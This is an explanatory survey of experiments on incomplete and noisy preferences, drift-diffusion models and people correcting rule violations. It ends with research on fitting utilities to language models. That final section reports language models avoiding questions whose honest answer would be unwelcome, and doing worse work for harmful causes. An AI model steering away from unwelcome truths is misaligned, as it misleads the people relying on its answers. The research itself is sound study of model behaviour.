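Most choice experiments force people to choose, so the experiments can't directly reveal gaps in people's preferences. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared forced choice with choice that people could defer. Students at the University of St Andrews saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end of the session, for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. One student in four won a headset, and only winners who had deferred at the menu that determined their prize paid the fee.

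About 35 per cent of those who could defer did so at least once, typically at around twelve menus. Among all who could defer, 71 per cent made choices with no cycles or reversals, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. The difference is statistically significant in the two experiments combined (p = 0.018), but not in either alone.

Part of this difference is expected, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of people who would have been consistent by choosing at random from the same menus, the figures became 61 and 57 per cent, a much smaller advantage for the group that could defer. In a separate experiment with lotteries, they found no clear overall difference between the groups.

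The personality questionnaire better supports the idea that forcing indecisive people to choose makes them inconsistent. When everyone had to choose, 47 per cent of the most indecisive third were consistent, against 70 per cent of the most decisive third. When people could defer, the figures were 78 and 72 per cent.

The economists also tested a model in which people choose a headset if they rank it at least as high as everything else on the menu and otherwise defer. For 81 per cent of those who deferred, this model fitted better than one with a complete ranking, but it fitted only 30 per cent of them perfectly. Some people may have deferred for other reasons. In the first experiment they could try the headsets before the final choice, so they might have deferred to learn more about them, although people deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they could not try them.

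### Letting people say that they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people directly about gaps in their preferences. They had 639 Americans compare gambles whose prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, people could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. The experimenters left out the "don't know" answers when estimating each person's preferences, and paid some participants according to the choice the estimate predicted they would make from another pair. People therefore had a reason to answer "don't know" when a guess would have been misleading.

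Thirty-nine per cent said at least once that they didn't know, but this was the answer in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. People seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. People also tended to say they were indifferent between similar gambles and didn't know when the gambles were very different, as we would expect if not knowing reflects a gap in their preferences rather than a difference too small to notice.

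Gaps could come from imprecise beliefs, like Mira's range of 0.4 to 0.6, or from imprecise tastes. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent reported a gap, but so did 36 per cent of those who were sure. When the experimenters gave new participants the exact probability, 37 per cent still reported one. More information about the odds would therefore not have helped most of these people rank the gambles.

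In another version, the experimenters hid some of the prizes or wrote them as complicated formulas, and 76 per cent of participants reported a gap in their preferences at least once. This shows that people are willing to report a gap when they lack information, but it is weak evidence about how often their tastes are incomplete.

The same 639 people also compared all the gambles without the option of saying that they were indifferent or didn't know. Their forced choices violated transitivity in 4.0 per cent of the cases that could test it, compared with 1.7 per cent for the strict preferences they gave when those answers were allowed. Counting violations that involved indifference raises the second figure to 3.3 per cent, and much of the improvement therefore depends on leaving them out.

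People also reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated, even though they had been free not to state them. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many reversals reveal gaps people don't know they have, because reversals were most common for the pairs other people said they couldn't rank. If every reversal counts as a gap, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. But they grant that people may choose with some randomness, and someone with a complete ranking could make occasional mistakes on difficult pairs. The 39 per cent is therefore a safer figure for gaps people recognise, and the 98 per cent is an upper limit for this experiment.

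Experimenters can also let people select several options, which makes indifference easier to see. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, did this with 138 people and 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and most were indifferent between at least some of the goods. Treating every hesitation as a sign of incomplete preferences would misdescribe them.

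Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, take the opposite approach and look for choices that could not come from any complete ranking within a broad range of types. Many of the choices that violated expected utility theory were of this kind. People in their experiment sometimes deliberately left a choice to chance, which the economists trace to three causes: indifference, a wish to hedge, and an inability to rank the options. Someone might toss a coin between two jobs for any of these reasons, so Mira's modeller could not tell from the toss alone which one applied to her.

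## Checking the models against how people deliberate

Mira signed with the museum once, so nobody can know whether she would have done the same on another evening. In a laboratory, people can face the same two options many times, and they often change their choice, even within a few minutes. Some may be indifferent or unable to rank the options. But others take one option, say, three times out of four, which looks like neither indifference nor a fixed ranking. A utility function that ranks one option above the other implies that the agent always takes the higher-ranked one, so to describe these people a modeller has to add something that varies.

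### Adding noise to utility

A *random utility* model adds the variation to the utilities. On each occasion, an option's utility is a fixed part, u, plus a random part, and the agent takes whichever option has the higher total. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, mention three ways to understand the random part. The agent may perceive the options imperfectly, or her tastes may fluctuate. Or the modeller may be pooling the choices of many people with different rankings, in which case u is an average and may not describe any one of them.

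If the random parts are independent and follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the result is the *logit* formula:

P(x rather than y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)) / λ))

Here λ is the amount of noise. Mira's final figures are 68 for the start-up and 60 for the museum. If λ is 8, she signs with the start-up with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. She then had a 27 per cent chance of signing with the museum, and her doing so needs no special explanation. If λ is 4, the probability that she signs with the start-up rises to 0.88.

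With more than two options, the probability of each is exp(u/λ) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole menu. The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore doesn't depend on what else is available, which is a probabilistic form of context independence. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that this can't be right in general. Suppose Mira is equally likely to choose the museum or the start-up, and then a second start-up just like the first makes her an offer. The formula gives each job a probability of one third, although the museum's should presumably stay at about half. The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options, when a mood that draws her to one start-up will also draw her to the other.

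Assumptions about noise matter even with two options. Suppose that on six evenings out of ten the museum seems better to Mira by 1, and on the other four the start-up seems better by 4. She would choose the museum 60 per cent of the time, although on average the start-up is better by 1. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out, we can't infer preferences from choice frequencies without assuming something about the noise, which we can't observe directly. They cite a set of data that favoured alternatives to expected utility when economists assumed that noise was equally large in every choice. When the economists let the amount of noise vary, expected utility did as well as its rivals.

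### Evidence that builds up

Random utility models leave out what happens between seeing the options and choosing. The *drift-diffusion model* represents it as a gradual build-up of evidence. Psychologists developed the model for tasks with a right answer, such as judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and later applied it to choices between snacks. It works as follows:

1. The balance of evidence starts at zero.
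2. It drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, with random noise of size s pushing it back and forth.
3. If it reaches +a, the person takes the better option. If it reaches −a first, she takes the other one.

The drift v represents strength of preference, and modellers usually take it to be the difference between the two utilities. The bound a represents caution, because it is how much evidence the person requires before she stops. When the bound is constant, two formulas follow:

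- Chance of taking the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))
- Mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With v = 0.5, s = 1 and a = 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 and the mean time is 2 × tanh(0.5) = 0.92. Doubling the bound raises the chance to 0.88 but more than triples the mean time.

| Person | Drift v | Bound a | Chance of taking the better option | Mean time |
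|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, hasty | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Weak preference, cautious | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.05 |
| Strong preference, hasty | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The probability of choosing an option again follows the logit formula, with v as the difference in utility and s²/2a as the noise. A modeller who recorded only choices would assign the same utilities to the cautious person and the person with a strong preference. Timing their decisions could distinguish them, because the cautious person takes four times as long.

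Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, show how to calculate the drift and the bound from choices and times. Setting s to 1 is harmless, because multiplying v, a and s by the same number changes nothing anyone could observe. If the bound is constant, p is the chance of the more frequent choice and T is the mean time, their formulas become:

- v = √((2p − 1) × ln(p / (1 − p)) / 2T)
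- a = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 2v

For p = 0.88 the logarithm is 2, so the numerator is 0.76 × 2 = 1.52. A mean time of 3.05 then gives v = 0.5 and a = 2, and a mean time of 0.76 gives v = 1 and a = 1, as in the table. In practice, the modeller first has to subtract the time it takes to see the options and press a button from the measured response time.

Two averages can't test a model with two free parameters, because some drift and bound will fit almost any pair. Fudenberg and colleagues propose testing whether the whole distribution of times matches the one that the calculated drift and bound would produce. They also derive that the bound should be the same for every pair of options and that the drifts should add up. If the drift is 0.2 for the start-up over the museum and 0.3 for the museum over staying put, it should be 0.5 for the start-up over staying put. This condition is stronger than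 transitivity, which requires only that the last drift be positive.

### Why choices alone are not enough

The drift-diffusion model is one of many competing models of choice. Bhatia, Loomes and Read (2021), in *Establishing the laws of preferential choice behavior*, found more than 150 mathematical models of choice and sorted them by eight properties. Many of these models overlap. For example, eleven give extra weight to large differences between options on a single feature, although some attribute this to emotion and others to perception or attention. If such different explanations predict similar choices, a good fit to choices is weak evidence for any one of them.

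Benhabib and Bisin (2008) argue in *Choice and Process* that evidence about the process can help even an economist who only wants to predict choices, as long as the model connects the process to the choice. This is a reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, the defenders of mindless economics, who could object that it doesn't matter which account is true. Adding someone's heart rate to a list of predictors might improve a forecast, but it would explain no more than the correlation between hot weather and ice cream sales does. The drift-diffusion model meets the condition because the same drift and bound determine both the choice and the response time. Clithero and Rangel found in 2013 that including response times improved predictions of new choices between snacks.

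Decision times can also reduce what a modeller has to assume about noise. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and longer to choose between two colours they like about equally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore assume that a choice takes less time the further apart the options seem at that moment. Mira would then choose quickly on the four evenings when the start-up seems better by 4, and slowly on the six when the museum seems better by 1. Her quick choices of the start-up suggest that the museum's 60 per cent may be misleading.

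They turn this into a general condition. Let p be the share of occasions on which someone chooses x, and let F(x) and F(y) be the shares of her x choices and y choices that she makes within a time t. If p × F(x) is at least (1 − p) × F(y) for every t, then x is at least as good as y to her, whatever form the noise takes. In other words, she must choose x at least as often as y within every time limit. Mira's choices fail this test because she would choose only the start-up under a short limit, so the modeller draws no conclusion about her preference rather than a wrong one.

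If the noise is symmetric, times can even reveal a preference between two options that a person has never compared. Suppose Mira usually takes the museum over a job at a bank and over a job in sales, but takes longer to turn down the bank. She presumably likes the bank job more than the sales job. But her times vary from one choice to the next, so the modeller has to know which ones to compare. Say she takes the museum over the bank 80 per cent of the time, and it is better by d on average. The museum then seems worse 20 per cent of the time and, because the noise is symmetric, seems better by more than 2d equally often. She chooses fastest in these latter cases, which make up a quarter of the times she takes the museum. The time that separates this quickest quarter from the rest is therefore how long she takes when the gap is exactly 2d. In general, if she takes the museum over a job with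 probability p, the modeller uses the time that separates the quickest (1 − p)/p of those choices from the rest. The longer that time, the smaller the average gap between the museum and that job.

The method depends on decision time and preference gap having the same relation in both comparisons. If Mira was slow to turn down the bank because its contract was longer and she wanted to be careful, her slowness would reflect a higher bound rather than a closer preference. A modeller who also had her choice frequencies could separate the two with the drift-diffusion formulas, but would then have to accept the rest of that model.

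### When to stop

If someone knows how much better one option is than the other but not which one is better, and each second of thought is equally burdensome, she should use a constant bound. This means she should require the same amount of evidence before choosing, however long she has already been thinking. Her slow choices will then be as accurate as her quick ones. But in many experiments, people's slower choices are less accurate. For snacks, a choice counts as accurate if the person takes the one they usually take or have rated higher.

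Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, explain this by assuming that people don't know in advance how far apart the options are in value. If the balance of evidence is still near zero after a long time, the options are probably close, so there is little to gain from thinking further. The best policy is therefore to require less evidence as time passes, with a bound that eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. They prove that for a given drift, accuracy falls with time if and only if the bound shrinks. This makes precise the idea that people end hard deliberations by accepting a smaller lead in the evidence for one option.

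Fudenberg and colleagues compare their model with an experiment by Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel (2010), in which 39 hungry students rated snacks and then chose between 100 pairs of them. On average, the students chose faster when they picked the snack they had rated higher than when they picked the one they had rated lower. A constant bound implies equal times for both kinds of choice, so a shrinking bound fits better. However, each pair came up only once, so Fudenberg and colleagues had to group pairs with similar ratings. If some pairs in a group were harder than others, the students would have chosen more slowly and less accurately on those pairs, even with a constant bound.

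Later evidence on whether the bound shrinks is mixed. When Guy Hawkins and colleagues (2015) compared models on a range of perceptual experiments with people and monkeys, constant bounds did better overall. A shrinking bound also would not show that people stop at the best moment. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the cost of thinking can change over time in any way, any bound is optimal for some pattern of costs. The claim that people stop optimally therefore has content only if the modeller has independent reason to assume a particular pattern, such as a constant cost. Adjusted utilities and redescribed options raise the same problem.

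### Where people look

The snack experiment was mainly about gaze. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel tracked the students' eyes and found that they tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer and the one they looked at last. To explain this, the researchers let the drift depend on where a person is looking. While the person looks at one snack, the other counts for only a fraction of its value, and a fraction of 0.3 fitted best.

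Suppose the left snack is worth 6 and the right one 5. The evidence drifts towards the left snack at a rate proportional to 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 while she looks left, and towards the right snack at a rate proportional to 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 while she looks right. If she divides her time equally, the drift favours the left snack by an average of 0.65. But if she looks right 60 per cent of the time, the average is 0.4 × 4.5 − 0.6 × 3.2 = −0.12, so the evidence drifts slightly towards the snack she likes less.

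People might also look longer at a snack because they already mean to choose it. Armel, Aurélie Beaumel and Rangel tested this in 2008 by controlling how long each item stayed on the screen. People were 6 to 11 per cent more likely to choose an appealing item when they saw it for longer, and 7 per cent less likely to choose an unappealing one. Attention therefore seems to influence choice, and to do so by amplifying what people feel about an item rather than simply making them like it.

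This effect is too small to overturn a strong preference, but it can change the choice when two options are close in value. It also supports Shepherd's suggestion that people influence their decisions through what they attend to. Two deliberations with the same utilities, beliefs and noise can end in different choices because the person looked at different things. A modeller who fitted utilities to these choices would mistake a habit of looking at the left side of the screen for a preference for the options shown there.

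### Whether choosing changes what people like

In the models so far, the values stay fixed while a person deliberates, and she only has to find out which is higher. But deliberation might change the values, or produce them. Preference reversals suggest that people work out some values only when asked, and in ways that depend on the question.

The oldest evidence that choosing changes preferences comes from an experimental design the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate some products, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists explained this as a way of reducing *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having given up something good.

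M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) showed that the ratings would spread apart in this way even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone's true values for two snacks are 7 and 5, but she rates both at 6 because ratings are imprecise. When she has to choose, she takes the one worth 7. If her second ratings are more accurate, they will be 7 and 5, and it will look as if choosing had moved them apart by 2, when her choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed. Chen and Risen proved that this happens under weak assumptions. They also ran a version of the experiment in which people gave both sets of rankings before choosing, and the options still spread apart, although the choice could not have caused it.

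An experimenter can correct for this by subtracting the spread found when people give both ratings before choosing, and some spread usually remains. A meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled about forty studies that controlled for the problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Chen and Risen's objection therefore casts doubt on the size of the effect in older studies, and on many claims about what makes it larger or smaller, but not on its existence.

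According to dissonance theory, people change how much they value the options after they choose. Douglas Lee and Jean Daunizeau (2020) argued that at least some of the change happens during the choice, because people think more about what each option is worth when the decision is hard. They asked people to rate snacks, choose between similarly rated ones, and then rate them again. People also reported how certain they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. The ratings moved apart more when people had been unsure of their first ratings, as expected if deliberation refines vague values. They also moved apart more when people were confident in the choice. If people were changing their ratings to relieve discomfort, the ratings should have moved apart more after doubtful choices, since those should cause more discomfort.

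This counts against dissonance as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that deliberation changed the values, because stable values with imprecise ratings could produce both patterns. People who are unsure of a rating probably give a less accurate one, so there is more error for the second rating to correct. When the true values are far apart, the choice will feel easy and the second ratings will be further apart. To show that deliberation changes the values, an experimenter would have to find the same patterns after subtracting the spread that appears without a choice.

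Some change does seem to happen after choosing. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations that they believed were flashing on a screen too briefly to see. Their choices could not reflect what they liked, so Chen and Risen's explanation doesn't apply, and they couldn't compare the destinations' merits. They still rated a destination higher after they had "chosen" it, but not after a computer had chosen it for them.

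In these experiments, the first ratings predict most choices well, and the changes are mostly between options that a person had rated about equally. The experiments therefore don't show that people start without preferences. Mira thought the two jobs were about equally good, so her ranking may have been vaguer in the first week than on the last evening.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

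People also revise their choices when they see that they have broken a rule they accept. In the 1950s, Leonard Savage found that his choices between some gambles violated his own theory, so he reconsidered, changed them and said that he had corrected an error. If most people would do the same, decision theory may describe what they are aiming at even when their choices violate it.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly students. Participants first saw six rules, drawn as patterns of coloured circles that stood for gambles. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or would rather choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. Then they made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had picked many of these choices because people tend to break the rules in them. Finally,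 participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

About 85 per cent of the time, people wanted the rule to determine their choices. To check that they weren't just accepting whatever the experimenters offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". People accepted these only about 10 per cent of the time. But people who accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it in 30 per cent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not accept it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

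| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a choice when the same pair comes back | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep to the same gamble when the menu shrinks | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a prize that both gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take a gamble with better chances of high prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
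| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made changes that did not remove the conflict.)

When people resolved a conflict by either dropping the rule or changing their choices, they changed their choices almost four times out of five. With the reversed rules, they more often dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. They are less sure why people left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, and suggest that some were tired or did not want to think about the question again.

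It is also possible that people had no firm preference in these cases and used the rule to form one. One participant said the choices that broke a rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose" and reported switching them all. If people did form their preferences this way, a revised choice is a new judgement that takes into account a reason the person had not considered before, rather than a correction like fixing a sum.

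### Which rules people keep

The table suggests that the answer depends on the rule, and Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) confirm this in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reanalysed the data so that people with many conflicts did not count for more than others, and compared each rule with its reversed version. People were clearly more likely to change their choices to fit the real rule than the reversed one for only two rules, transitivity and keeping to the same gamble when the menu shrinks. People also often changed their choices to fit the repetition rule, but too few had accepted its reversed version for the comparison to show much. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people had already found that people changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and 31 per cent of conflicts with its reversed version.

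Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about shrinking menus on 451 Americans online. The main result held but was much weaker. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. Laboratory participants had corrected 71 per cent by the same measure. About half of the online participants also accepted the reversed rule, so many were probably not reading carefully.

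Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. This fits most of the results in the table, but people may also break the independence rule because they disagree with it. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people written arguments about the rule, and most of those who had broken it continued to do so.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment to give people a fairer chance to disagree. They left out the reversed rules, which might have made the real ones look better than they are. They also displayed the gambles so that people could see what they would miss by choosing one rather than the other. In one of their questions, a random number decided which column of the following table would pay out:

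| Chance of the column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second has a 38 per cent chance. The rule about better chances therefore requires everyone to take the first. But if the last column comes up, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing, when the second would have given her €30. If she wants to avoid regretting that, she has a reason to take the second gamble. A modeller could keep the rule by describing her outcome as "nothing, having missed €30", which is the same fix as splitting Maurice's staying at home into two options.

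The researchers tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn and had everyone review all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that were clearly one or the other, about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes.

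Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which participants each team counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted a rule at the start, which leaves out those most likely to break it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. It fell from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for the rule about better chances.

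The paper's own count may instead overstate how many violations were intentional. It includes anyone who declined a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing, but such a person may have misunderstood the rule or not wanted to think again. People left their view of a rule unchanged in 90 per cent of cases. However, 29 per cent of intentional violations came from people who had changed their minds about the rule, compared with 3 per cent of mistakes. The people behind that 29 per cent, at least, had accepted the rule, seen what it required and decided to keep their choices.

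## Fitting preferences and utilities to artificial agents

Many participants in Bonn broke a rule of decision theory on purpose. Some AI researchers have argued that advanced AI systems won't break such rules, because others could exploit a system that did. If they are right, a modeller could use expected utility theory to predict the behaviour of such systems before anyone builds them.

### The argument from exploitation

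The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an early version of the argument in 2007, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. As Bales (2023) sets it out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, it has three premises:

- Exploitability: an agent that violates completeness, transitivity, continuity or independence would accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
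- Informativeness: knowing that an AI system behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three premises. The first two imply, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility, and the third makes this conclusion useful.

The first premise fails for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than risk C to get A, however small the risk. It would pay a penny to remove even a one in a billion chance of C. The penny buys a lower chance of C, so the agent's loss isn't guaranteed, though paying may look foolish. Designers might not want to prevent this behaviour. For example, a system that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would accept some finite loss to remove any chance of that suffering. Bales thinks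 a modeller could still assume continuity for simplicity.

Elliott Thornley disputes the same premise by challenging completeness. *There Are No Coherence Theorems* reviews the theorems that writers on AI safety have cited for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or lose out. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't concern losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments are money pumps, which an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid by never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't work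 against such an agent either.

One reader commented that completeness seems reasonable, and asked for a realistic case of a powerful and useful system without it. The reader also doubted that the writers Thornley quotes had claimed so much, and argued that a very powerful AI system might violate the conditions only over something trivial that never comes up, which would hardly affect the case for worrying about it. Thornley answered that the target was the weaker claim that every agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility will do worse than it could have in at least one situation, and that no theorem implies even this weaker claim. Bales, who is interested in modelling behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose, but leaves the question open.

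Thornley seems right about the theorems, but the reader is also right that, in practice, a modeller could treat a system as an expected utility maximiser if the only gaps in its preferences concerned options that nobody would ever offer it.

### Whether AI developers would remove exploitable preferences

The case for the second premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, and being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales accepts that this creates some pressure towards consistency but doubts that the pressure is strong. Companies compete in ruthless markets, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like those of Guala's hiring committee. Either these cycles rarely do damage or voting has advantages that outweigh the damage.

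Consistent preferences also give an agent only limited protection against exploitation. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and control the goods it wants. Lying, making threats or using superior knowledge of the stock market is often easier, and these methods can work even when the victim's preferences are consistent.

Consistency also takes resources. Developers could instead spend the effort on making the system better at finance, and maximising expected utility over very detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable. An AI system designing its successor may have another reason not to make the successor consistent. If the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences must lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then give up resources to get A rather than C, even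 though its designer prefers C to A.

Bales therefore suggests the weaker premise that development pushes AI systems towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in common situations where people could exploit them.

Even this would predict little without a limit on what the utilities can be. If an agent pays to exchange an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, a modeller can remove the cycle by counting an apple now and an apple later as different outcomes, much as finer descriptions made Herb's share purchases consistent. To predict anything, the modeller has to know something about what the agent wants, and Bales suggests that this knowledge may be more useful than the expected utility model.

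### Fitting utilities to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, asked which they preferred, and fitted utilities to the answers. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Developers had not intended some of these preferences, such as valuing the lives of people of some nationalities above others. Early critics objected that the results changed with the wording of the questions.

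The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write a list of outcomes.
2. They ask the model to choose between many pairs of them, preferably in both orders.
3. They find the utilities under which the observed choices are most likely.
4. They use these utilities to predict choices between pairs that they held out, meaning that they did not use them in step 3.

Step 3 needs a rule for turning utilities into probabilities. One can use the logit formula, or, as Mazeika and colleagues did, a rule based on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

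P(x rather than y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1.2 and y averages 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.8), or 0.79.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) applied this method to seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using four kinds of outcome: saving people of a given religion, saving people of a given nationality, saving animals of a given species, and adopting a given policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome. Some of these choices were probably easy to predict, because the first three kinds of outcome also varied in how many lives were saved, and a model that simply favoured larger numbers would be predictable. But accuracy was still 92.1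 per cent for policies, which did not include a number of lives saved.

So a single ranking describes these answers very well. But the held-out pairs had the same form as the pairs used for fitting, so this check can't answer the critics' objection about wording. It also doesn't show whether the ranking affects anything the models do besides answering such questions.

### Offering models what they prefer

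Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking each model to write entries for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. The entries were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three other language models then compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have done better work for the ones they ranked higher.

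Over 8,400 comparisons, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect of preference. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it.

| Entry counted | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
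|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome promised | Less preferred outcome promised | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a great effort | Not told to | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" at the task | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause promised | No cause mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Telling models to make an effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they had not already been writing as well as they could. Larger differences in utility did not help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent rankings don't show that a model has desires that motivate its behaviour.

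This is strong evidence against assuming that a fitted utility is a motive, but it doesn't quite show that the models are indifferent to the outcomes. A model that treats the sponsor as fictional, or thinks that extra effort won't affect who wins, would expect no benefit from working harder, however much it values the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure these beliefs.

The harmful causes show that a promised outcome can affect the quality of the work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose them because developers had probably trained models to avoid such things, not because of their place in any model's ranking. The worse entries could be a trained reaction to harmful text rather than an attempt to stop the sponsor.

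Fitted preferences seem to carry over to some other behaviour. In another 2026 study, which Zhou and Ackerman describe as the closest to theirs, Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their pattern of refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's ranking may therefore predict what it recommends better than how much effort it puts into a task.

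### Choosing a task and then doing it

The best evidence that fitted preferences reflect something real comes from an experiment in which the choice had a consequence for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one part of the experiment, the tasks were questions to answer. Most came from Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write whatever they liked and then constructing questions that would lead to similar writing.

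The leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, followed by requests to explain a concept and requests to solve a technical problem. All 20 models avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. The gap between a model's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked types of question was usually large enough to imply that it would choose the highest-ranked type 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted figures imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

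Models also chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required equally long answers. The difference was larger in more capable models.

Pairs of models ranked the types of question similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79, which random answers would not produce. Agreement was weaker for work tasks from different industries, where the median correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6. More capable models also had fewer cycles in their preferences over questions (a correlation of −0.67), which supports what Mazeika and colleagues found with hypothetical outcomes.

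Part of that trend may come from models that tend to choose whichever option is in a certain position. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For work tasks, it was −0.25 after a similar exclusion, too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for measuring how consistently the models choose, but not for finding out whether more capable models have more settled opinions about the tasks.

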